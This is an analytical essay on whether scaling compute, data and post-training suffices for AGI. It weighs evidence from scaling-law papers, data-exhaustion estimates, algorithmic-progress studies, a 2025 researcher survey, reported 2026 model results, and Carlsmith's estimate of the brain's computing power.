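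So GPT-5 counts against the crude rule that the model with the most training compute is the best, as do other large runs. Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, by Transformer's account, but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat its competitors. These cases are consistent with the milder claim that more compute helps when the method stays the same. OpenAI was still scaling in 2025, but in post-training. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could multiply this kind of post-training compute by ten every four months. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments as well as final runs, also rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Defenders of scaling must still concede that OpenAI gained more from a new method than from a several-fold larger pretraining run.

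### The compute behind the 2026 models

Epoch AI expected the exception to be short. Post-training had been cheap to scale up because it started small. Once it made up a large share of the training budget, tripling it would cost almost as much as tripling the whole budget, and Epoch AI expected post-training to keep growing at its existing rate for not much more than a year. GPT-6 would therefore probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, though a shortage of good data or training tasks could prevent this.

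OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at a site in Texas in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company used more than 100,000 GPUs there for pretraining, according to 吕's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks, which would hold 72 GPUs each, but it also quotes Greg Brockman, who refers to GPUs, not racks.

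The number of FLOP in a training run depends on how many chips it used, how long it lasted, and at what precision and utilization the chips ran. Each of these chips can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 of them ran at 35% utilization for 90 to 165 days, the range for GPT-4.5, they would perform between 7 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Lower precision could raise the total. You had not expected a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, so Astra may have been slightly ahead of his forecast.

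OpenAI may not have been the first to reach this scale. In a 2026 forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the year's largest models, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. He estimates that they have about 10 trillion parameters and use about 1.3 trillion of them for each token. Nesov bases the size estimate on the memory and speed of the server racks that have to run the models, so it is an informed guess about what would make sense to build.

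Astra, the product of the larger run, scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 162, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* adds that Fable 5.1 remained ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). These improvements are real, but they don't measure the effect of scaling well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and the company also used other models to help supervise the training, so nobody outside it can separate the effect of the extra chips from the rest.

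### More data and more varied data

Feng and colleagues write of larger models "with diversified data" as though size and variety increase together, and in practice they often do. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For GPT-3, it built a larger model and added a much larger crawl of the web, two collections of books and English Wikipedia to the training data.

Chinchilla is good evidence that more data helps even without more variety. Hoffmann and colleagues drew its text from the same collection as Gopher's, in slightly different proportions, but used almost five times as much. To measure the effect of variety, a researcher has to change the mixture while holding the model and the total number of tokens fixed. Every added token of code or Swahili then replaces a token of something else, so the change helps only if the new material is more useful than what it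 replaces.

Training on computer code helps language models with other kinds of tasks, up to a point. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) trained models with 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters on different proportions of code and ordinary text, then tested them mostly on tasks unrelated to programming. Reasoning in ordinary language was best when a quarter of the data was code. Knowledge of facts was slightly worse at that proportion, fell by about 31% when three quarters of the data was code, and almost vanished in a model trained only on code. We would expect this pattern if code teaches something about following steps but little about history or geography.

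The order of the training data also mattered. The best recipe started with equal parts code and text, continued mainly with text, and ended with a small, high-quality selection that included code. Compared with training on text alone, this raised reasoning scores by 8.2% and knowledge scores by 4.2%, in relative terms, and multiplied coding performance by 12. The models were fairly small, and the gains outside programming were modest.

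Training a model on more languages can lower its accuracy. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) kept a model's size fixed and increased the number of languages from 7 to 100. Its average accuracy on a reasoning test in the original seven fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. They called this the curse of multilinguality and found that using a larger model reduced it.

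Whether a language benefits from multilingual training depends on how much text it has. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained more than 10,000 very small models covering over 250 languages. For languages with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as enlarging their own datasets by up to 33%, especially when the other languages had similar grammar. Languages with plenty of text did worse when trained alongside others. As the researchers added more text in other languages, performance eventually fell even for languages with little text, probably because the models had run out of capacity.

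In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) used 774 training runs, on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, to estimate how much extra capacity a model needs to handle more languages. They estimate that doubling the number of languages without loss of quality requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much training data in total. Each language then gets only 83% as much text as before, so the model does learn something about each language from the others, though not enough to avoid a larger training run.

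### The size at which images, speech and text stop competing

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same trade-off for different kinds of signal in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They ran over 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, among them text, images, speech, code and descriptions of molecules. The models had 8 million to 30 billion parameters and saw 5 to 100 billion tokens. For a model trained on two kinds of data, they fitted this formula:

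L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − S + F/N^f + H/D^h

L₁ and L₂ are the losses that the separate scaling laws for the two kinds of data predict, and N and D have the same meaning as in the Chinchilla formula. S is the most that training on both kinds together can lower the loss. The last two terms measure competition, and F, H, f and h are constants that the researchers fit separately for each pair. In a small model with little data, the competition terms are larger than S, so joint training is worse than separate training. These terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but S stays the same. At some size they equal S, and beyond it joint training is better.

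The formula predicted that combining speech and text would start to help rather than hurt at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on both, and it clearly outperformed the models they had trained on speech or text alone. This is the best piece of evidence for the link Feng and colleagues draw between scale and variety, because increasing the model's size turned a harmful mixture into a helpful one. The predicted point applies to one pair of data types and one way of converting sound into tokens, so it is not a general threshold.

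A different model design may also reduce the competition. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models on images and text. The models did better when they had separate groups of parameters, only some of which were active for each token. Some groups came to specialize in images and others in text, without instruction from the researchers.

### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

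In robotics, the effect of variety is easier to see. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) had people demonstrate tasks such as pouring water and putting a computer mouse in place, using many objects in up to 32 environments. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested the trained robots over 15,000 times, in rooms and with objects new to the robots.

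The robots' performance in new environments rose roughly as a power law with the number of training environments and objects. More demonstrations in the same environment added almost nothing beyond a threshold. Using this result, the team had four people spend one afternoon collecting demonstrations of two new tasks, and the robots then succeeded about 90% of the time in unfamiliar environments. However, the tasks were short, and each robot had learned only one of them.

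Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported a similar pattern for household chores in *π0.5* (2025). As the number of homes and other locations in the training data rose to about a hundred, the robot's performance in a new home approached that of a version trained in that home. Training also used data from other kinds of robot, web images and spoken instructions, and the robot did worse when the company removed some of these sources.

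Mixing data from different robots can require a large model, just as mixing speech and text did. For *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), 21 institutions pooled recordings from 22 types of robot. A model with 35 million parameters benefited from the pool when a laboratory had few recordings of its own, but when a laboratory had many, the model did no better than one trained only on those. A model with 55 billion parameters gained even then, though it had also learned from images and text on the web, so its size may not fully explain the gain. Generalist AI, another robotics company, described a threshold in *GEN-0* (2025), after training on 270,000 hours of recordings. Its models with a billion parameters stopped absorbing new data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving.

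### Tasks that get worse or follow no curve

Some abilities decline as models grow. Feng and colleagues themselves mention that larger versions of GPT-3 were more likely to accept false claims. To find more such cases, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, with prizes for tasks on which larger models did worse. They accepted eleven tasks. One asks the model to finish a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models have memorized the saying more thoroughly and are more likely to give the usual ending despite the instruction.

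Several of these declines reversed at larger scale. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the eleven tasks, using up to 540 billion parameters and five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. Scores still fell steadily on only four tasks, while on six they fell at first and then rose. Medium-sized models may be good enough to detect a distraction in the question, while only larger ones can ignore it. The reversals are reassuring about the long run, but a developer who had extrapolated from the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction.

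Longer reasoning has not removed the problem. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found tasks on which models became less accurate the longer they reasoned. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, which the models took into account more as they reasoned longer.

Outright reversals are less common than irregularity. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that only 18 of 46 practical tasks (39%) followed a simple scaling trend. On the other 28, performance jumped suddenly, rose and fell, fluctuated too much to show a trend, or declined. They also showed that a small adjustment, such as measuring the loss on a different collection of text, could change which tasks looked predictable or even which of two training sets looked better.

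They reanalyzed data from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024), which had reached a more optimistic conclusion. The two results are compatible because Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error over many tasks, where irregularities in single tasks partly cancel. Their models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and small models often score near chance on hard tasks, which makes any trend difficult to see. For Feng and colleagues' claim, this means larger models have been reliably better on the whole, but the record for any particular ability is much less consistent.

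### Failures that nobody publishes

A company can choose not to release a disappointing model, and a researcher may never write up a new data mixture that made no difference. The "countless cases" would then include only successes.

Some failures could certainly be hidden, because outsiders can examine only a small part of the record. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Most of this work was presumably exploration, which is expected to produce many negative results, so the figures are weak evidence of how often scaling itself failed.

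Defenders of scaling reply that developers have predicted results in advance, and that selection after the fact cannot explain a correct prediction. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately forecast the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without using partial results. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. This prediction was good for most levels of difficulty, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in compute to forecast its largest model's score on a science test, and that the forecast was slightly too low.

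These forecasts are stronger evidence than a list of good models, because a wrong formula would be unlikely to stay accurate over such a large extrapolation. But both companies published the forecast together with the result, so either could have left out a forecast that missed. The inverse scaling contest is less open to this objection, since its organizers rewarded failures and still found none that met their standard for the two higher prizes. Controlled tests at larger sizes are also becoming practical. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, calculated that a single site could by then repeat GPT-4's training every day or two. A developer could use such a site to vary only model size or only the data mixture, and publish its predictions before the runs began.

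## Whether scaling alone is enough

Premise 7 of the argument for scaling is that its gains will be enough for AGI. People usually debate whether scaling "alone" will be enough, and they often disagree because they mean different things by "alone". In the narrowest meaning, a developer trains a larger model on more text to predict the next token and changes nothing else. A wider meaning covers everything leading laboratories now do, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools such as a program that runs code, and assumes only that each gets more compute and data. In the widest meaning, scaling includes any future method that improves with compute, so almost no result could count against the premise.

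### Disputes about the word "alone"

Gary Marcus uses the narrow meaning. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he rejected the idea that developers could reach AGI "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs". As an example, he quoted Nando de Freitas, who wrote in 2022, while at DeepMind, "It's all about scale now!" But de Freitas went on to list compute efficiency among the remaining tasks, and making a model more efficient usually means changing the method.

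Marcus calls longer reasoning "a new thing to try to scale", separate from the pure scaling that he thinks failed. Under his definition, GPT-5's success with less training compute than GPT-4.5 is evidence against scaling. Someone who also counts reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as scaling could agree with him about every measurement and still conclude that OpenAI had only moved its scaling to another stage.

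The same ambiguity affects a more mathematical dispute. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that scaling one model is not enough and that AGI needs systems of cooperating agents. If different tasks have different best parameters, a single set of parameters has to be a compromise. The paper calculates that a team of specialists would need far fewer examples than a single model. The calculation assumes that tasks divide cleanly, that a router sends nearly every question to the right specialist, and that the single model starts with no knowledge of the division.

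A large network can learn to divide tasks among its own parts. Many developers already use a design called a mixture of experts, which has separate groups of parameters, and some of these models learned to use different groups for images and text. Teams of agents, proposed as an alternative to scaling, are often copies of one large model. Running such a team uses more compute for inference, which is also scaling in the wider sense of the term.

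Few developers still defend the narrow claim, since the leading laboratories have all added reinforcement learning. A more useful question is whether the methods available at a given date would reach AGI given only more compute and data. The date matters because the methods of 2024 could fall short even if those of 2026 are enough.

### What each gain costs

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that scaling brings diminishing returns. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues published, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it requires grows that fast. Ord concludes that the scaling laws are "a proof of poor but predictable scaling".

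The factor of a million overstates the difficulty somewhat, because it is based on the whole loss, including the part that no model could remove. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss still takes about 50 times the compute, and each further halving multiplies the compute by about 50 again.

Small improvements in accuracy can nevertheless make a large difference to users. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the arithmetic for long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task. The longest task it completes half the time then has this many steps:

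H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

H is about 7 at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. The last improvement is less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Real models can do better or worse than these figures, because their accuracy can change during a long task and they can sometimes correct their mistakes.

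The arithmetic supports Ord's opponents only if errors per step fall quickly as compute grows. To double the length of the tasks it can complete, a model has to halve its error rate per step. If that rate fell only in proportion to the reducible loss, each doubling would take 50 times the compute, a poor return by most standards. No law connects the error rate to the loss, so their reply shows that diminishing returns in loss need not mean diminishing returns in usefulness, but it doesn't show that the returns are good.

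Whether such gains justify their cost also depends on the value of completing longer tasks. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, a participant pointed out that if value is proportional to the human working time saved, a task twice as long is worth only twice as much and cannot justify more than twice the cost, though the participant thought this too simple. Ord grants that real-world benefits may grow much faster than technical scores, and that a system able to replace more than half of human labor could justify enormous spending. His argument therefore concerns the price of AGI and whether developers can keep paying it. It does not show that scaling would fail with an unlimited budget.

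Ord has extended the argument to newer methods. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He bases this on charts for OpenAI's o1 model, in which a hundredfold rise in inference lifted the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold rise in reinforcement learning lifted it only from about 33% to 66%. If he is right, most further progress of this kind will come from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use of the model.

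Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, and that a better training recipe can more than double the slope of such a curve. It also points to the falling cost of reaching a given score. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months.

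Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Yet the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. These findings support both Epoch AI's argument that existing abilities soon become cheap and Ord's concern that the newest ones remain expensive. They also suggest that the first AGI might cost far more to run than an equally capable system a few years later.

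### How much text is left

Scaling also requires data, and developers have enlarged their training sets much faster than people write new text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) estimates that the searchable web held about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text seemed good enough for training. Training on the good text repeatedly could be as useful as having three to five times as much of it. If a developer keeps a fifth of the total and repetition quadruples its usefulness, the result is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens, which is close to the paper's central estimate.

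The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had historically grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. The full projection gives a median date of 2028 for reaching that size, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Developers who train small models on extra text to save on inference would reach it sooner.

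Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a training run that used all this text efficiently would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is roughly 50 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, if the estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Astra is right. A 50-fold increase would remove half of the remaining reducible loss. So even the narrow kind of scaling can go further before text runs out, though at recent growth rates it would reach that limit in only a few years.

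The allowance for repetition comes from experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, published in 2023. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they found that about four passes over the same text do negligible harm, that meaningful gains continue to roughly 16 passes, and that the gains end at 40. Heavier repetition can make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million parameters, trained on only 200 million tokens, began to overfit after too many passes: they fitted the training text ever more closely while their loss on new text rose. The formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted cannot describe this rise, and they excluded most of the runs in which it happened.

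Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition more directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* They trained models on repeated text, then found how much fresh text gave the same loss. Tokens in a second pass were worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens then fell, and it reached half the value of fresh tokens after this many passes:

R = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

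D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, R is about 5.5. The 4.5 extra passes are then worth half as much as fresh text, so the collection is worth 1 + 4.5/2, or about 3.3, times its original size. This falls within the range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed, near the lower end.

Training repeatedly on the same text helps only up to a point. When Chai and Xiong kept the amount of unique text constant, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. In their fitted curves, more compute eventually raises the loss, however the developer divides it between a larger model and more passes. The models were tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers may not apply to frontier models.

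Developers have other sources of data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Developers can also have models write synthetic data, often through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. This is good evidence that synthetic data can reduce the compute needed for training, but weaker evidence that it can produce models more capable than the current best, because distillation relies on a larger model that has already been trained.

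Practice on checkable tasks avoids that problem. A model can attempt a proof or a program that nobody has written before, and learn from its success when a proof checker or a set of tests confirms the result. This doesn't work for every task, since no program can reliably check a business strategy or a legal judgment. Ord thinks benchmark progress is less representative than it used to be, because developers train most heavily on abilities they can check.

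The shortage of text is therefore a serious objection to the narrow kind of scaling but a weaker one to the wider kind. Even people who took it seriously early on rarely considered it the main worry. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling.

### What today's methods may lack

Other critics think more compute and data would not help enough because the models lack something that AGI needs. Marcus argued in 2022 that predicting words is not the deep comprehension that true AI would require, and warned that scaling laws are observations that could stop holding. In 2025, he pointed to errors by xAI's Grok 3, which was trained with 15 times the compute of Grok 2. It described an earthquake in Montana that had never happened and could not correctly label the parts of a bicycle.

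Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that AI systems lack a world model, which would let them predict the consequences of actions before taking them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, raised a related objection in its report *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. The chapter on robots and other physical agents says that text leaves out the everyday knowledge its readers already share, and that watching video does not teach a system how to act. It adds that a body is a sufficient basis for learning cause and effect, but not a strictly necessary one.

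Scaling alone may also not enable models to learn on the job. Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends, so a model that works for a company all year does not gain skill the way an employee would. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, put more weight on generalization. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with big computers.

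Defenders of scaling can point out that large models have already gained abilities that nobody designed. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. It lost what it had learned once the examples were no longer in the prompt, but software can now save notes for a model to read later. Notes are probably not a full substitute for learning that changes the parameters. A surgeon could not become more skillful just by keeping a diary, because much of the skill is hard to put into words.

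LeCun's objection applies most directly to models that learn only from text. Reinforcement learning lets a model act in a computer program or a simulated room and learn from what happens. That may give it a world model, at least for the environments it trains in.

Sutskever's comparison with people shows that current methods are inefficient, and Ord likewise notes that the human mind does not need an entire internet of data. This comparison is good evidence that a better method exists, but only weak evidence that current methods cannot reach AGI, because an inefficient method may still succeed with enough compute and data.

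Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that he would bet there is "another new architecture to find" that would be as big a gain as the transformer was over the LSTM, an earlier kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Marcus reported this under the headline *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. The headline goes further than the quoted words, because Altman predicted that someone could find a better design but did not say that AGI depends on it. His prediction is still in some tension with his statement fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Anyone confident that current methods are enough would have less reason to look for a "mega breakthrough", although a cheaper route would still be worth finding.

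### Gains from better algorithms

Much of the past progress came from better methods, which is another reason to doubt that scaling alone produced it. Researchers usually measure this algorithmic progress as the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. If the factor is 3, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute.

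The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who analyzed language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. In their summary, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they warn that different statistical models give a wide range of rates and that the estimate covers only pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the estimate with Amodei's guess and with a figure from *The Price of Progress*. The three are similar, although the figure from *The Price of Progress* concerns the cost of using models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range for the period after 2023 when post-training is included and only the most efficient model at each level of ability is counted.

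| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Amodei | Models of 2025 | about 4× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference, 2024–2025 | about 3× |
| MIRI | Matching an existing ability, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in 2026 | 10× (80% range 2× to 50×) |

All these figures are uncertain, because developers rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks soon become too easy. Parker Whitfill argues that Ho and colleagues' method could overstate the growth rate by up to nine times. Even so, recent progress is hard to attribute to compute alone. Ord uses figures of about 4 times a year for compute and 3 times for algorithms, which would make algorithms responsible for about 40% of the growth in effective compute.

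Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) complicate this division in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced a small transformer's modern components with older ones to measure how much compute each had saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, together saved less than a factor of ten at that size, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times.

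Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same loss, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times as much. They extended these curves to the compute budgets typical of 2023, where they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the switch from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla split of compute for 3.7. Everything else adds a factor of only 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefits grow with scale make up 88% of the gain.

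If this is right, it makes little sense to ask how much of the progress was due to scale and how much to algorithms. A researcher comparing the two designs with little compute would have seen a modest gain in efficiency, which became enormous only as developers increased their compute. But the same increase would have achieved far less with LSTMs. A new architecture of the kind Altman expects might also look unimpressive in small tests, so a limit on compute could slow the search for better algorithms as well as their use.

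The evidence for the exact numbers is thin. The transformers in the study had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the results extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude in compute. The effect also matters less over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's. Compute may have only tripled in that time, which leaves little room for a scale-dependent algorithm's advantage to grow.

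Better data may account for much of the rest. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters count improvements in training data as algorithmic progress, though he relies on experience and gives no detailed evidence. Epoch AI finds the idea plausible, noting that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than algorithmic advances that depend on scale. Those improvements are hard to credit to scaling in the narrow sense of using more training compute, but a developer who pays for millions of new practice tasks is still scaling up its training data.

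### What AI researchers thought in 2025

The AAAI report also included a survey of researchers, in which 76% of those who answered the question said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

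Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other physical agents, so the 76% is presumably a share of fewer than the full 475 respondents. People with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to take part. The sample also included relatively few people from the companies that train the largest models, who know more about the unpublished results but also have a financial interest in scaling.

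The Decoder reported the survey under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the question was broader, since "current AI approaches" could include reinforcement learning, robotics and everything else in use at the time. These researchers were therefore more pessimistic than the headline suggests, because they doubted that scaling any of these approaches would be enough. The report came out in March 2025, though, when models trained to reason at length were only about six months old, and respondents may have differed on whether these counted as current.

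In the section on reasoning, 61.8% of respondents estimated that symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit rules and logical statements, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

### The predictions and the results of 2026

Progress in 2026 was faster than many skeptics had expected. In March the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments. Humans could solve all of them, while the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

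AI also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. "Quantifying the mathocalypse", a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

These results refute the claim that the approach had stalled. In November 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen had said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and in February 2025 Marcus wrote that the companies were making only "mild improvements". The proofs also rule out the idea that such systems can only repeat solutions they have seen, because no solutions to these problems existed. They are evidence, too, against the view that neural networks need a new kind of architecture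 to reason at a high level.

These results do not show that scaling was enough, because the methods changed as well as the scale. The gap of nearly 30 points between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups suggests that the software around a model can matter too. Google DeepMind used a team of AI agents, guided by a mathematician, to prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. A proof checker, which is a symbolic program, verified the main theorems, so the respondents who expected a large role for symbolic techniques have some support. The results are also consistent with Marcus's narrow claim that data and GPUs would not be enough without new methods.

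Mathematics suits current methods because a computer can check a proof and a model can practice on as many problems as developers can supply. Marcus and Ord had warned that progress in domains where answers can be checked might not carry over to others. The proofs do not settle that question. They also provide little evidence about learning on the job, since a system that can prove a famous theorem may still fail to learn an office's unwritten rules over several months.

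Ord's main forecast is also untested. In early 2026 he expected only a slight slowdown that year and a larger one from 2027. He estimated that developers could still increase the compute used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched that used for pretraining, and then perhaps tenfold again.

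## How much computation AGI would take

Premise 1 of the hardware argument is that AGI needs far more computation than today's platforms provide. A developer would need computation to train the system once and to run at least one copy fast enough to be useful. To replace much human labor, companies would also have to run millions of copies at a cost that competes with wages. Current machines could be adequate for one of these tasks and fall far short for another.

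Training an AI system can take far more computation than running it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture. Training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much.

Most estimates of the computation an AGI would need start from the human brain, because it is the only system that everyone accepts as generally intelligent. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report on the brain's computing power for the foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He warns that these experts may have leaned towards low estimates.

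### From synapses to FLOP

The brain has roughly 10¹¹ nerve cells, or neurons, which signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes cross from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses. In his own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith puts the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and assumes that each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times per second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the spike rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second.

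The next step is to decide how many FLOP a computer would need to imitate each arrival. In the simplest model, a spike adds one number to the receiving neuron's running total, which takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. He also allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for working out whether it fires. The whole estimate is then

F = S × r × c + n × d

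F is the FLOP/s for the brain, S the number of synapses, r the spikes per second, c the FLOP per spike at a synapse, n the number of neurons and d the FLOP/s for each neuron's firing decisions. The lowest values give 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and the highest give 2 × 10¹⁷, which Carlsmith rounds to 10¹³ and 10¹⁷.

The formula leaves out learning, which changes the synapses over time, and other kinds of signals, such as slow chemical ones. Carlsmith doesn't expect either to raise the total much. Learning is probably slow enough that the computation it needs fits within the same range, and most of the other signals are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

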